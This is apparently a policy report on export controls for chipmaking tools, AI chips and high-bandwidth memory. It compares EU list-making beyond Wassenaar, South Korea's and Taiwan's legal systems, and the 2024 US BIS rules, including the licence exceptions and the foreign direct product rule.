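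The Commission read Article 17 to include promises that some Wassenaar members make when the whole group cannot agree. This reading is plausible but not obvious. The article refers to commitments that states have accepted "as members of" the regimes, which could be read to cover only what a regime has itself adopted, and Wassenaar had not adopted these items. Cyprus was not a Wassenaar member when the white paper appeared, which may be why the recital includes the word "also". An exporter challenging a refused licence could argue that the Commission had exceeded its power, but the argument would be harder to win because neither the Parliament nor the Council blocked the list.

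The update changed whether the Union can join as a bloc. When Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025, the EU had no working method for controlling chipmaking tools outside the regimes. By November 2025 it controlled the tools in the first Dutch order, including the most precise immersion scanners. An Austrian company now needs a licence to export one of these tools even if its government has not notified it.

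The method is slow, however, as these tools had already been on the Dutch list for more than two years when the EU added them. Russia can no longer keep an item off the EU's list, but a single member state may be able to, because the 2025 update relied on acceptance by all the member states and it is unclear from Article 17 whether fewer would be enough. As long as the Commission uses this route, the common list is therefore likely to contain only what the most reluctant government will accept.

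The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported on 14 September that the Commission had updated the list again, adding equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, single-wafer cleaning equipment and some advanced computing chips. The update drew partly on Wassenaar's 2025 decisions and partly on additional commitments by the member states. The chipmaking tools probably came from the member states' commitments, since the changes Wassenaar announced for 2025 did not mention any. On the previous year's timetable, the new list would have taken effect in mid-November.

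Finland already controlled advanced chips and the Netherlands already controlled cleaning tools, so governments seem to have come to use national lists to test controls for the common EU list. One government adds an item on its own, others study or copy the entry, and after a year or more all of them accept it.

The Commission's power to amend the list also has a time limit. The regulation granted it for five years from 9 September 2021 and renews it automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses of the power and argues for renewal, but it is dated 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for objections, so it can hardly have influenced the decision. The new list announced in September 2026 suggests that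 the power continues.

### Central or national control

The white paper also raised the idea of a new legal power that would let the EU adopt common controls quickly, without waiting for the regimes. So far the results have been more modest. In April 2025 the Commission issued a Recommendation on coordinating national lists, which Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency, describes as one of the white paper's main proposals. The white paper had suggested that governments send each other their draft lists for comment. A recommendation is not binding, so governments can skip this step.

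The Commission had also wanted to bring forward its evaluation of the whole regulation to early 2025, but it announced the start in June 2026. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026, and no proposal to change the division of powers has followed yet.

The first argument for more central control is that the single market lets exporters avoid a strict member state's controls by shipping through a laxer one. Companies in strict states also lose sales to competitors in lax ones, which discourages governments from acting first. German business shares some of this concern. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, supported the white paper and asked for a more coordinated approach.

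One member state's export controls can also have consequences for the others. If China challenges a Dutch control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission has to defend it on behalf of the EU, even though the Dutch had no duty to consult anyone before adopting it. China may also retaliate against the EU as a whole. According to the white paper, a member state with an important technology faces pressure from allies and threats from China at the same time, and would have a stronger negotiating position with the backing of the single market. The Dutch acted on this reasoning in November 2026, when they sought and received support from Germany, France and three other member states against the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua.

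The opposing argument is that export controls are security decisions, which the government responsible for a country's defence should make. That government usually holds the intelligence about a suspicious buyer and may not want to share it with 26 others. The regulation already allows a member state that stops an unlisted export because of a weapons risk to withhold details that are too sensitive. The costs are also very uneven. A majority of governments could vote for strict controls on lithography machines knowing that only the Dutch would lose much revenue, or vote against controls that the Dutch consider essential. The speed of the 2023 Dutch order also supports national control.

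This argument is weaker as a matter of law. Under *Werner*, member states can make their own control lists only because EU law authorises them to, and the EU could change that law.

The Commission has the better case on this point, because a faster common procedure need not replace national lists. If Article 9 stayed in place, a government could still control more items than its neighbours whenever it saw a threat. It would lose only the freedom to control fewer items than the common list requires, which is what creates the gap in the single market.

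Licensing is harder to centralise. Even when member states use identical control lists, 27 national authorities decide which Chinese buyers may receive a machine. Before approving the sale of an Annex I item, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction. If one has, the authority must consult that state. It can still approve the sale if it explains why. The white paper did not propose to take licensing decisions away from national governments.

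## South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had to amend a statute before it could control items outside the four multilateral regimes, because until August 2024 its trade law tied the control list to them. The European Commission, by contrast, got around Russia's veto in Wassenaar by reading an existing rule broadly. Taiwan belongs to none of the regimes, and its control list was never tied to them in the way South Korea's was. It copies its main dual-use list from the EU and separately restricts sales of wafer-making equipment to China.

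### Article 19 before August 2024

South Korea's export controls rest on its 1987 Foreign Trade Act. Article 19 authorises the trade ministry to designate "strategic items", which nobody may export without a licence. The ministry lists them in the annexes to a public notice, which it can change without a vote in the National Assembly. Japan's METI has the same freedom.

South Korea's old rules limited which items the ministry could designate for control. In CSIS's translation, it had to designate them "in accordance with international export control regimes". CSIS reads this as allowing only items that the regimes' members had adopted by consensus. On that reading, when Russia blocked a chipmaking tool in Wassenaar, it also kept the tool off the Korean list. Japan's government only has to find that an export would interfere with international peace and security, which it can decide alone.

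The ministry did have some power over unlisted goods, because it can require a "situational licence" for goods that are not strategic items but might end up in weapons programmes. South Korea stayed out of the sanctions on Russia in 2014 but joined them in March 2022 and then used these licences heavily. Hwawoo, a Korean law firm, counts 57 items that needed one for export to Russia in 2022. By September 2024 the number had risen to 1,402, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), and that year's additions included construction machinery, batteries and machine tools.

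In principle, the ministry could have restricted chipmaking tools for China in the same way, but it would have had to name China alongside countries under sanctions and argue that the tools might help someone build weapons. It has not done so. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026) reports that a draft form from July 2026 lists five destinations for exporters of such goods to choose from: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. Article 19 thus prevented Seoul from using the country-neutral listing that the Dutch and the Japanese used, and left it with an alternative more openly hostile to China.

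### "Equivalent" cooperation

The National Assembly passed an amendment on 25 January 2024 that took effect on 21 August. It allows the ministry to also list items in accordance with what CSIS translates as "the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change* translates the phrase as "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", which makes it clearer that the cooperation must be comparable to the regimes.

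South Korea can now list a tool that Wassenaar has not agreed on, but the Act's wording does not seem to let it list one that no other country controls. Chambers describes a related July 2024 change to the Act's enforcement decree as a legal basis for "unilateral" controls. That description is probably too broad, because the decree carries out the Act, which still requires cooperation with other countries.

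It is less clear whether the 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would qualify. CSIS thinks the amendment may cover it. An understanding between three governments is "multilateral" in the ordinary sense, and the lack of a binding text should not matter much, since the regimes are not treaties either.

But unlike the regimes, the 2023 understanding has no founding document, known members, regular meetings or published list, and South Korea was not a party to it. The ministry must also designate items "in accordance with" the cooperation, which is awkward when nobody outside the three governments knows what they agreed to control. The Dutch and Japanese governments both presented their controls as national decisions, and a Korean toolmaker challenging a listing could quote those statements to argue that there was no cooperation for South Korea to follow.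 Secrecy helped protect the first three governments from Chinese retaliation, but it also made their deal a weaker legal basis for controls by a fourth government.

South Korea could fix most of this by copying the descriptions in the Dutch and Japanese lists, which are public, and recording its participation in a short memorandum. It did something similar during the Cold War, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States that brought it into line with COCOM's ban on exports to communist countries.

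Since 2025 the ministry has also had a better precedent than the 2023 deal. When the EU added chipmaking tools to its common list that year, it recorded in its official journal that all 27 member states had accepted commitments to control them. The ministry can much more easily call this multilateral cooperation because the commitments are on the public record, whereas the three governments in the 2023 deal decline to discuss it.

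### An etching tool, before and after

Suppose that in early 2024 a Korean company wanted to sell a Chinese memory factory a machine that etches deep, narrow holes. Japan had listed machines of this kind in July 2023, but assume that no multilateral regime had. The Korean trade ministry therefore could not add the machine to its list, however dangerous it thought the sale. It could demand a situational licence only if it saw a risk of use in weapons, and such a risk is hard to show for a factory that makes memory for phones. Without that risk, Korean law would have let the company ship the machine without a licence.

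From 21 August 2024, the ministry could add the machine to the list as a matter of multilateral cooperation, modelling its entry on the Japanese one. This need not take long, as the ministry's most recent changes show. It published a draft on 13 July 2026, took comments until 12 August and planned to apply the new list from 1 September, seven weeks after the draft. Once the machine was listed, the company would have to verify the identity of the buyer and the end user and apply for a licence, which the ministry could refuse.

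A licence would also give the ministry some control after the sale. If a foreign customer asks a Korean exporter to consent to a resale, the exporter must first consult the licensing authority. The exporter must also stop and consult if it begins to doubt who the customer is or how the customer will use the item, even after the sale is complete. The 2024 amendment introduced penalties for breaking the conditions of a licence, whereas Japan's METI cannot punish an exporter who breaks a promise to report a resale.

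South Korea has not yet seriously tested these powers. Exporting a strategic item without a licence carries up to five years in prison or a fine of three times the item's value, with higher penalties if the exporter meant to help a weapons programme. But Chambers describes only four criminal cases, none involving chips. The fines were at most 20 million won (roughly $15,000) per defendant, and the court suspended the only prison sentence. A toolmaker with a large Chinese order would probably worry more about losing future licences than about these penalties.

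### What Seoul has listed

The ministry used its list cautiously at first. In December 2024 it proposed adding 21 items, including quantum computers and 3D printing. According to Asia Business Daily's *Medical devices to Russia can be exported with prior notification*, it based the proposal on "discussions within the international export control regime". Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* dates the final notice to 28 February 2025.

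CSIS wrote the following month that South Korea had not joined the Netherlands and Japan in restricting advanced chip technology outside the regimes. The United States had reached a similar view in December 2024, when it extended its foreign direct product rule to Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory. Chambers likewise reported in August 2025 that Seoul had made no independent designations, and described the 21 items as covered by the regimes. But the ministry used the word "discussions", which leaves some doubt about whether the regimes covered all 21, since Wassenaar members had also discussed quantum computers and 3D printing without reaching consensus. Although nobody said so, some of the items may therefore have depended on the new wording in Article 19.

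By spring 2026 the ministry was treating chip controls as a subject for regular talks with industry. In April it held its first trade security dialogue with companies to gather their views for trade negotiations and policy (Electronic Times, 2026, *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*).

The proposal of July 2026 went much further than the list of 2025. BKL, which is the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains that the ministry wanted to align its lists with the regimes and with "comparable multilateral cooperation", so it was now relying openly on the idea that the amendment had introduced. The draft reorganised the existing entries for chipmaking tools and added these:

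| Kind of equipment | Examples in the Korean draft |
|---|---|
| Deposition | Atomic layer deposition; cobalt plating; tools that fill gaps with tungsten; tools that form ruthenium from organometallic compounds |
| Epitaxy | Machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium |
| Lithography | Machines that the existing Wassenaar-based entry does not cover |
| Mask protection | Pellicles for EUV lithography |

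Several of these, including the cobalt and ruthenium tools and the pellicles, match what Japan listed in July 2023. South Korea was preparing to control them about three years after Japan did. BKL names no etching tools among the additions, so Seoul may still not have used its new power for the machine in the example above. Nor does BKL mention high-bandwidth memory, the Korean product that matters most for AI, in its summary of the main changes.

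South Korea buys its advanced scanners from ASML, but its lithography entry can still have an effect because export controls also apply to used machines. If the entry covers immersion scanners, a Korean chipmaker will need a licence to sell an old one to China, and a dealer will find it harder to avoid the Dutch controls by going through South Korea.

The draft also tightened the rule for AI chips. The existing entry covered only chips with both a total processing performance (a standard measure of computing power) of at least 6,000 and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The draft dropped the connection requirement. An exporter could ship a chip with a total processing performance of 8,000 and a connection of 500 gigabytes per second without a licence under the old entry, but would need one under the new entry. The change would prevent designers from avoiding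 the control by slowing the connection while keeping the computing power.

Exporters felt the tighter policy by September. Oral (2026), in *Çip ihracatında izin krizi*, reported on 15 September that some Korean permits for chip equipment were taking more than two months instead of a few days. Companies were redesigning products to get around the restrictions, which raised their costs by up to 20 per cent. The new list cannot have caused delays of that length, since the ministry planned to apply it only from 1 September, so officials must already have been handling applications more slowly under the earlier rules. The redesigns suggest that companies took the controls seriously, though a product altered to avoid needing a licence may still be useful to a Chinese factory.

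### Blocking transfers for industrial reasons

South Korea has a second system that never depended on the regimes. The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the trade ministry designate "national core technologies", of which there were 76 in early 2025. According to Shin & Kim's *첨단기술, 국가핵심기술 및 전략기술 관련 제도의 비교* (2025), Article 9 covers technologies that have high technical and economic value or strong growth potential for the related industries, and whose leakage abroad could seriously harm national security and the economy.

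Under this test, the ministry can act because a foreign competitor would catch up with a Korean company. Unlike under the Foreign Trade Act, it does not need to show that another government controls the technology or that an army could use it. A company that holds a listed technology must protect its facilities and obtain approval before exporting the technology, and the ministry reviews foreign investment in the company. The definition refers to leakage abroad in general, so a transfer to an American partner can need approval, just as a transfer to a Chinese rival can.

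For the etching tool, this law would matter most if the Korean company wanted to license its designs to a Chinese firm or set up a joint venture. If the designs were a national core technology, the ministry could have stopped that deal even before August 2024. The law matters less for the sale of a finished machine, because the buyer can use the machine without necessarily learning how to build one. The technology law therefore partly addresses the problem of Chinese toolmaking, but it does little to limit what Chinese chip factories can buy.

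It also addresses theft, which export licensing does little to prevent because someone who plans to smuggle out a factory's process data will not apply for a licence. In September 2024 South Korean police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of trying to steal trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker.

The National Assembly and the ministry have strengthened this system more readily than the export control list. Since 22 July 2025 the ministry has been able to tell a company to apply for a ruling on whether it holds a national core technology (Shin & Kim, *개정 산업기술보호법 시행령의 주요 내용 및 시사점*, 2025). Before that, a company could more easily avoid the rules by never asking for a ruling. In October 2026 the government announced plans to review sales and closures of companies' overseas subsidiaries, review more foreign takeovers, and close gaps at universities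 and small firms (주, *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대*, 2026). Reviewing subsidiary sales makes sense because South Korean chipmakers have large factories in China, and a buyer might also acquire the knowledge of how to run them.

The difference in pace is understandable, because the technology law protects Korean companies' lead, while a list-based control mostly reduces their sales. Both can still keep technology from China, so Washington has a reason to welcome a Korean refusal to transfer it, whatever the motive. But a government that blocks transfers to protect its industry may approve one when the industry would profit from it.

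### Taiwan's strategic high-tech commodities

Taiwan's leaders see the chip industry as part of the island's defence. In 2021 President Tsai Ing-wen called it a "silicon shield" against attack. Taiwan therefore had its own reasons to keep chip technology from China well before the American rules of October 2022.

Taiwan's export controls rest on Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act, passed in 1993, which created a system for "strategic high-tech commodities". The economics ministry's International Trade Administration runs the system. Taiwan cannot vote on the lists of the multilateral export control regimes, so it takes its main dual-use and military lists from the EU. It keeps three more lists for exports to North Korea, to Iran, and to Russia and Belarus.

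Taiwan gets a detailed and widely understood list without negotiation by copying the EU's. But its general list changes after the EU acts and Taiwan updates its copy, so Taiwan could add the first group of Dutch-controlled tools to that list in November 2025 at the earliest.

Taiwan can already restrict exports of some chipmaking equipment to China. It requires a licence for exports to "restricted regions", which include Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and China. China counts as restricted only for 12 categories of semiconductor wafer-making equipment. A Taiwanese company needs a licence to ship this equipment to China, even if it could export the same equipment more freely to a friendly country.

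Taiwan has written a country-specific control into its ordinary trade rules. German officials told CSIS that they could adopt such a control only through sanctions, and the Dutch avoid one by keeping their licensing country-neutral. Taiwan could use trade rules partly because it is outside the export control regimes and the EU, and partly because it had less to gain from pretending that it had no particular country in mind. The 12 categories cover equipment rather than chips, and they do not include everything a chip factory needs.

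Taiwan also publishes an entity list of people and companies subject to restrictions, and it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. This was a considerable step, because three months earlier no ally had publicly imposed US-style end-user controls on such companies. Taiwanese exporters now need permission to send strategic high-tech commodities to either company, so the controls on these two buyers cover more than the 12 categories of equipment.

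Taiwan's end-use controls cover only the risk of weapons of mass destruction, so they do not apply to an unlisted item merely because it is going to an advanced chip factory. Taiwan has no services controls, so it has less power over repair work and advice than even South Korea, whose services controls cover weapons of mass destruction.

### Money and engineers

Taiwan makes up for some of this by controlling investment and people. In 2002, two decades before the American chip controls, the economics ministry issued guidelines that limit Taiwanese companies' investment in chip manufacturing, design, packaging and testing in China. A company that builds a factory there brings trained staff and working methods as well as machines. By restricting the investment, the government can stop that transfer before anyone applies to export a tool.

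In June 2022 Taiwan's government announced amendments to the National Security Act that created a list of national core technologies. The list covers manufacturing technology for chips of 14 nanometres and below, along with some packaging and chip security technology. It strengthens the protection of trade secrets, so it resembles the Korean technology law more than an export control. Under related changes, people who work on these technologies at companies or research institutes, and employees of organisations that receive substantial government funding, must pass a strict review before travelling to China.

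Taiwan had already prosecuted leaks under its Trade Secrets Act. In May 2017 prosecutors charged a former engineer at TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, with passing sensitive information to Shanghai Huali Microelectronics.

The travel review cannot stop engineers from helping a Chinese company remotely. In August 2024 DSET, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government, reported that the Chinese firm Bitmain had hired Taiwanese engineers to work for it this way, which DSET calls "remote poaching". The engineers helped Bitmain design advanced AI chips, which TSMC manufactured and another Taiwanese company, ASE, packaged. A services control could have stopped them if Taiwan had one that covered chip design.

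### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC made the Ascend 910A, an AI processor, for Huawei in 2019. It stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American export controls, and Huawei had to leave whole lines of business for a time. In 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made chip in a newer Huawei product.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights examined the Ascend 910B, the successor to the 910A, and found components that TSMC had made. The Wire China reported that TSMC had been manufacturing chips for the Chinese chip designer Xiamen Sophgo, which then passed them to Huawei. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation and in January 2025 introduced stricter checks for chip manufacturers.

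CSIS also cites a TechInsights examination of a Huawei laptop that contained a 5-nanometre chip from TSMC. Huawei could have bought the chip before the cut-off and stored it, so the Sophgo case, which involves a known intermediary, is stronger evidence of a continuing leak.

The rules that restricted TSMC from supplying Huawei were American. Taiwan's own rules barely applied, although CSIS presents the case as one in which Chinese firms exploited loopholes in Taiwan's export controls. The 12 categories for China covered wafer-making equipment, but Sophgo was buying finished chips. Taiwan's general list followed the EU's, which did not yet include the AI processors that the United States controlled. The investment rules did not apply because TSMC was not building anything in China, and the travel rules did not apply because no engineer had to go there. Huawei was not yet on Taiwan's entity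 list, and the customer was Sophgo anyway.

Taiwan's strongest China-specific legal power therefore covered chipmaking tools, although the island influences China's AI industry most by manufacturing chips. The focus on tools was reasonable while the main worry was that China would copy Taiwan's factories, but it was poorly suited to a Chinese buyer that only wanted those factories to make its chips.

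Taiwan's listing of Huawei in June 2025 closes part of the gap. TSMC now has a legal reason under Taiwanese as well as American law to refuse an order it knows is for Huawei. But a manufacturer that takes an order from an unlisted design company still has to work out who will receive the chips. An entity list helps only if the manufacturer checks more than the name on the contract, for example by asking why a small customer needs a large and powerful processor.

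### Two opposite starting points

The table compares the two systems as CSIS described them in March 2025, together with the later changes.

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral regimes | Member of all four | Member of none |
| Source of the dual-use list | The regimes and, since August 2024, equivalent cooperation | The EU's list |
| Chip tool controls specific to China | None | 12 categories of wafer-making equipment |
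| Named buyers | Denial list based on UN sanctions | Own entity list, with Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| End-use controls | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Services controls | Weapons of mass destruction | None |

South Korea's law explains only part of its delay. About 19 months passed between the reported deal in Washington and the day the amended Article 19 took effect. Another 23 months passed before the ministry proposed a list that clearly matched the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools. During that second period, the ministry had the legal basis to act but chose not to use it fully. Korean companies' large investments in China are a more likely reason for that wait than the law. The law does not fully explain the first period either, since the amendment needed only a short phrase and the government could have asked the National Assembly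 for it sooner.

South Korea had tied its law closely to the regimes. This made it a reliable member while they worked, but unexpectedly left it unable to update its controls when Russia began to block the regimes' decisions. Taiwan was not a member, so it had to decide for itself which governments to follow. It could follow the EU on most goods and still set its own rules for China.

Taiwan is easier to include in a plurilateral arrangement than its diplomatic position suggests. Most governments do not formally recognise it, so signing an agreement with it would be awkward for them. But Taiwan already adopts other governments' control lists without signing anything, and the Netherlands, Japan and the United States publish theirs.

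## The 2024 US rules that exempted allies with matching controls

In 2024 BIS issued two rules that made how the US treated an ally depend partly on that ally's own export control law. The September rule lets exporters ship certain sensitive goods without a licence to countries that control the same goods. Under the December rule, the US claims control over many chipmaking tools made abroad, but generally requires no US licence for tools shipped from any of 33 listed countries, which include Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

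### A licence exception for countries that match

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on 6 September 2024. It covers quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking tools, technology for gate-all-around transistors, and machines for 3D-printing metal. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to control these items. The October 2022 rules were aimed at China, but the 2024 rule requires a licence for every destination, including allies. BIS presumes that it will approve exports to a group of close partners and refuse exports to China, and it decides case by case for most other countries.

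The rule also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). To qualify, a country must put an item on its own control list, with technical parameters that "substantially align" with the American ones. BIS then lists the country for that item in a table on its website. The country does not have to sign an agreement. Countries qualify item by item, so one can qualify for quantum computers without qualifying for 3D printers.

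In October 2024, an American company could ship one of the newly controlled etching machines to a factory in Japan without a licence, because Japan controlled such machines too. To ship one to a factory in South Korea, it had to apply for a licence, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have approved the sale. The exemption therefore mostly spares close allies paperwork and delay. BIS argued in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), that this would foster innovation among the countries that adopt the controls.

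### Who qualified, and for what

By 2 December 2024, 14 countries besides the United States had qualified for at least one item, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Four rows in that document show how much coverage varied.

| Item | Qualified on 6 September | Added by 2 December |
|---|---|---|
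| Machines for 3D-printing metal | Italy, United Kingdom | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Certain dry etching tools | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom | Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
| Gate-all-around transistor technology | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia |
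| Quantum computers | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |

The exemption dates closely follow changes in national law. Japan's order of 8 September covered quantum computers and gate-all-around technology, and BIS added Japan to both rows nine days later. The Netherlands had controlled advanced lithography for a year but did not qualify for any exemption until December, after it adopted its second national list, which included metal 3D printers. South Korea and Taiwan do not appear in the December table.

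BIS listed the United Kingdom in every row of the table from the start, without the restrictions it attached to some other countries' entries. The UK's 2024 national list must therefore already have matched the American rule on quantum items, chipmaking tools, transistor technology and 3D printing. Only Italy had the same complete coverage on 6 September. Because the United Kingdom has left the EU, it could adopt these controls without fitting them into the division of powers between the EU and its member states.

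The table's quick growth is weak evidence that the exception led any country to adopt controls. Six countries were added in the three months after the rule appeared, but governments usually need longer than that to draft controls, and BIS had said it expected more countries to follow soon. For most of the six, the exception was probably a reward for controls they had already decided to adopt.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

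In this informal practice, which CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one", like-minded countries harmonise their controls on items that the multilateral regimes have not listed. Unlike the proposals to continue formally without Russia, it does not require any country to leave Wassenaar or found a new organisation.

*US Deploys New Playbook for Plurilateral Export Controls* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the September rule as a way to build and recognise such ad hoc agreements. No membership list is published, so the BIS table is probably the best public record of who takes part. American law still requires the United States to propose the items to the relevant multilateral regime, so the national lists are formally a stopgap. However, Russia can keep them in place indefinitely by refusing consensus in that regime.

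Under the exception, BIS compares only the technical parameters of each country's controls, not whether its government would refuse a Chinese order that BIS would refuse. The exception also covers only items on which the partners had already reached what BIS called "broad technical agreement". Chipmaking tools that other countries had not agreed to restrict were a harder problem for Washington.

### How a chip brings a foreign machine under US law

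The United States addresses that problem mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which is a family of rules, each with its own list of items and destinations. In their usual form, they apply to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as a production machine, is a product of that technology.

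The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a third link on 2 December. A covered chipmaking tool now falls under US law if it contains something made in such a plant. BIS said that Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology, or on chips that nobody could have made without it.

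Chipmaking tools need chips to run their motors, sensors and controls, and nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment. BIS therefore presumes that any chip comes from a plant with the American link that the rules require. It tells exporters to treat even one chip inside a covered tool as a "red flag" that they must resolve before shipping.

An exporter can rebut the presumption only by tracing every chip in the machine through production and finding that no relevant American tool was used at any stage. BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of production. CSIS concludes that the rule treats "effectively all chips on earth" as American. This slightly overstates the law, since the red flag is only a presumption, but few toolmakers could rebut it.

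BIS also narrowed the usual allowance for foreign products with no more than a quarter controlled American content. A covered tool bound for China no longer qualifies if it contains a controlled American chip, however cheap, unless one of the country exemptions applies.

### One tool from South Korea, one from Japan

Chipmakers connect the layers of stacked memory by etching deep holes through silicon and filling them with metal. The December rule covers a machine that etches these holes if it is designed to make them at least ten times as deep as they are wide, removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, and keeps variation across the wafer below 2 per cent. Suppose a Korean company and a Japanese company each build a machine that makes holes twelve times as deep as they are wide, at 8 micrometres a minute and with 1.5 per cent variation. Both machines contain ordinary control chips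 from Taiwan, and both are going to the same Chinese memory factory, which is not on the Entity List.

| Step in the test | Shipped from South Korea | Shipped from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine fit a covered description? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have an American link? | Presumed, because it contains chips | Presumed, because it contains chips |
| Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that it is going to China? | Yes | Yes |
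| Does the exporter's country have an exemption? | No | Yes |
| Does this rule require a US licence? | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No |

The destination step covers Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, including China. If the factory makes advanced-node chips, BIS applies the strict licensing policy from its end-use rule, under which it generally refuses applications to supply a Chinese-owned plant. Otherwise, it may consider the Korean application case by case.

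The Japanese machine passes through the same first three steps, so it too is "subject to" US export regulations, but the exemption removes the licence requirement. Japan then decides under its own law whether to allow the export, and its 2023 list includes tools that etch deep, narrow holes. If a model fell outside Japan's technical thresholds, the December rule would still not require a US licence, because the exemption does not depend on whether Japan controls that machine.

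The exemption depends on where the exporting company is located. A Korean toolmaker's subsidiary in Japan could use it, but a Japanese toolmaker's subsidiary in Singapore could not. The exemption excludes any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, so a Chinese firm cannot get around the rule by buying a toolmaker in Japan.

### Why 33 countries are exempt

The exempt countries are every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. BIS says it chose them because their governments belong to multilateral regimes and have the authority to control the relevant chipmaking tools. It does not say that they have all used this authority. Hungary and Bulgaria get the same exemption as the Netherlands, whether or not they have added any tools to their own control lists.

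Both reasons also seem to apply to South Korea, a regime member whose amended trade law had taken effect more than three months before the rule. BIS may have considered the new authority too narrow or too uncertain. More likely, it left South Korea off the list because Seoul had not yet used that authority for chipmaking tools, but that standard would also have excluded some of the countries on the list.

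A country outside the 33 can still earn an exemption for a tool by adopting "equivalent" controls. The December rule is stricter on this point than the September one because the country must list the item and also apply "the same license review policy" as the United States. An exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a country qualifies.

South Korea must pass that test, while Japan is exempt because it is on the list. Japan itself might not pass, since it reportedly does not apply a presumption of denial. CSIS expected that South Korea might win an exemption by matching the American controls. The controls on chip tools that Seoul proposed in July 2026 would help with the first half of the test, but a Korean exporter would also need BIS to accept that Seoul refuses the same sales that the United States refuses.

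### Sales to named companies

The December rule also covers sales to certain Entity List companies that BIS marks with a "Footnote 5" because of their role in making advanced chips. For these companies, it covers a much wider range of tools and parts, including less advanced equipment. It applies when a marked company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, and when the item will go into equipment that such a company makes or orders. A marked Chinese toolmaker therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having a supplier buy the parts.

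The 33 countries are generally exempt here also, unless the exporter has a Chinese parent company. A South Korean exporter needs a US licence only for one new category of tools, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control on the item. That category includes the mid-range immersion scanners that the Dutch had begun to control in September 2024. A Taiwanese exporter needs a licence for almost all the covered tools.

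BIS will normally consider an application case by case if an exempt foreign product does the same job. This gives a Taiwanese company an argument for approval when a Japanese competitor can sell the Chinese buyer a similar machine without a US licence. BIS can still refuse, and it can set a stricter policy for a particular company.

### High-bandwidth memory

South Korea's position is worse for high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI processors need and, according to BIS, still get from abroad. The new control measures memory bandwidth density:

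density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack of high-bandwidth memory needs a licence for export to China if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as it did for every stack in production in December 2024. The control covers memory sold by itself, while memory already built into a processor is subject to the rules for that processor.

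An earlier foreign direct product rule, for advanced computing, brings Korean-made memory under this control. BIS presumes it will approve sales to foreign-owned companies in China and refuse sales to Chinese ones. The control has no list of exempt countries. CSIS suggested that matching controls might one day exempt South Korean memory as well as tools, but the December rule allows that exemption only for tools.

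A limited exception helps companies from the United States and partner countries that use packaging plants in China. It covers memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 300 gigabytes per second over 100 square millimetres has a density of 3, so it might qualify. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant.

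If the plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and its partners, it must return the finished chips to the memory exporter for counting. For example, if the exporter sends 10,000 stacks and gets back chips containing only 9,880, the 1.2 per cent loss exceeds the 1 per cent limit. The exporter must then explain the loss before sending the chips on to their designer. If it cannot, it must report the loss to BIS within 60 days.

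### Sovereignty and reward

The objection to these rules is that a government normally controls only exports from its own territory and, to some extent, what its citizens do abroad. The United States has neither connection when a Korean company ships a Korean machine from Korea to China. Its claim to control the sale may depend on a cheap control chip that a Taiwanese factory made with an American machine. The American rule then forbids the sale, even though the Korean government may have reviewed and allowed it.

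Other governments can use the same reasoning. CSIS notes that China has given itself the power to apply export controls outside its borders. An ally that accepts a US claim to control a product because of one chip in it will find it harder to object if Beijing makes the same claim because of Chinese materials.

BIS replies that the December rule only holds foreign-made tools to restrictions that American tools already face. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, defended the rule that month by saying she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

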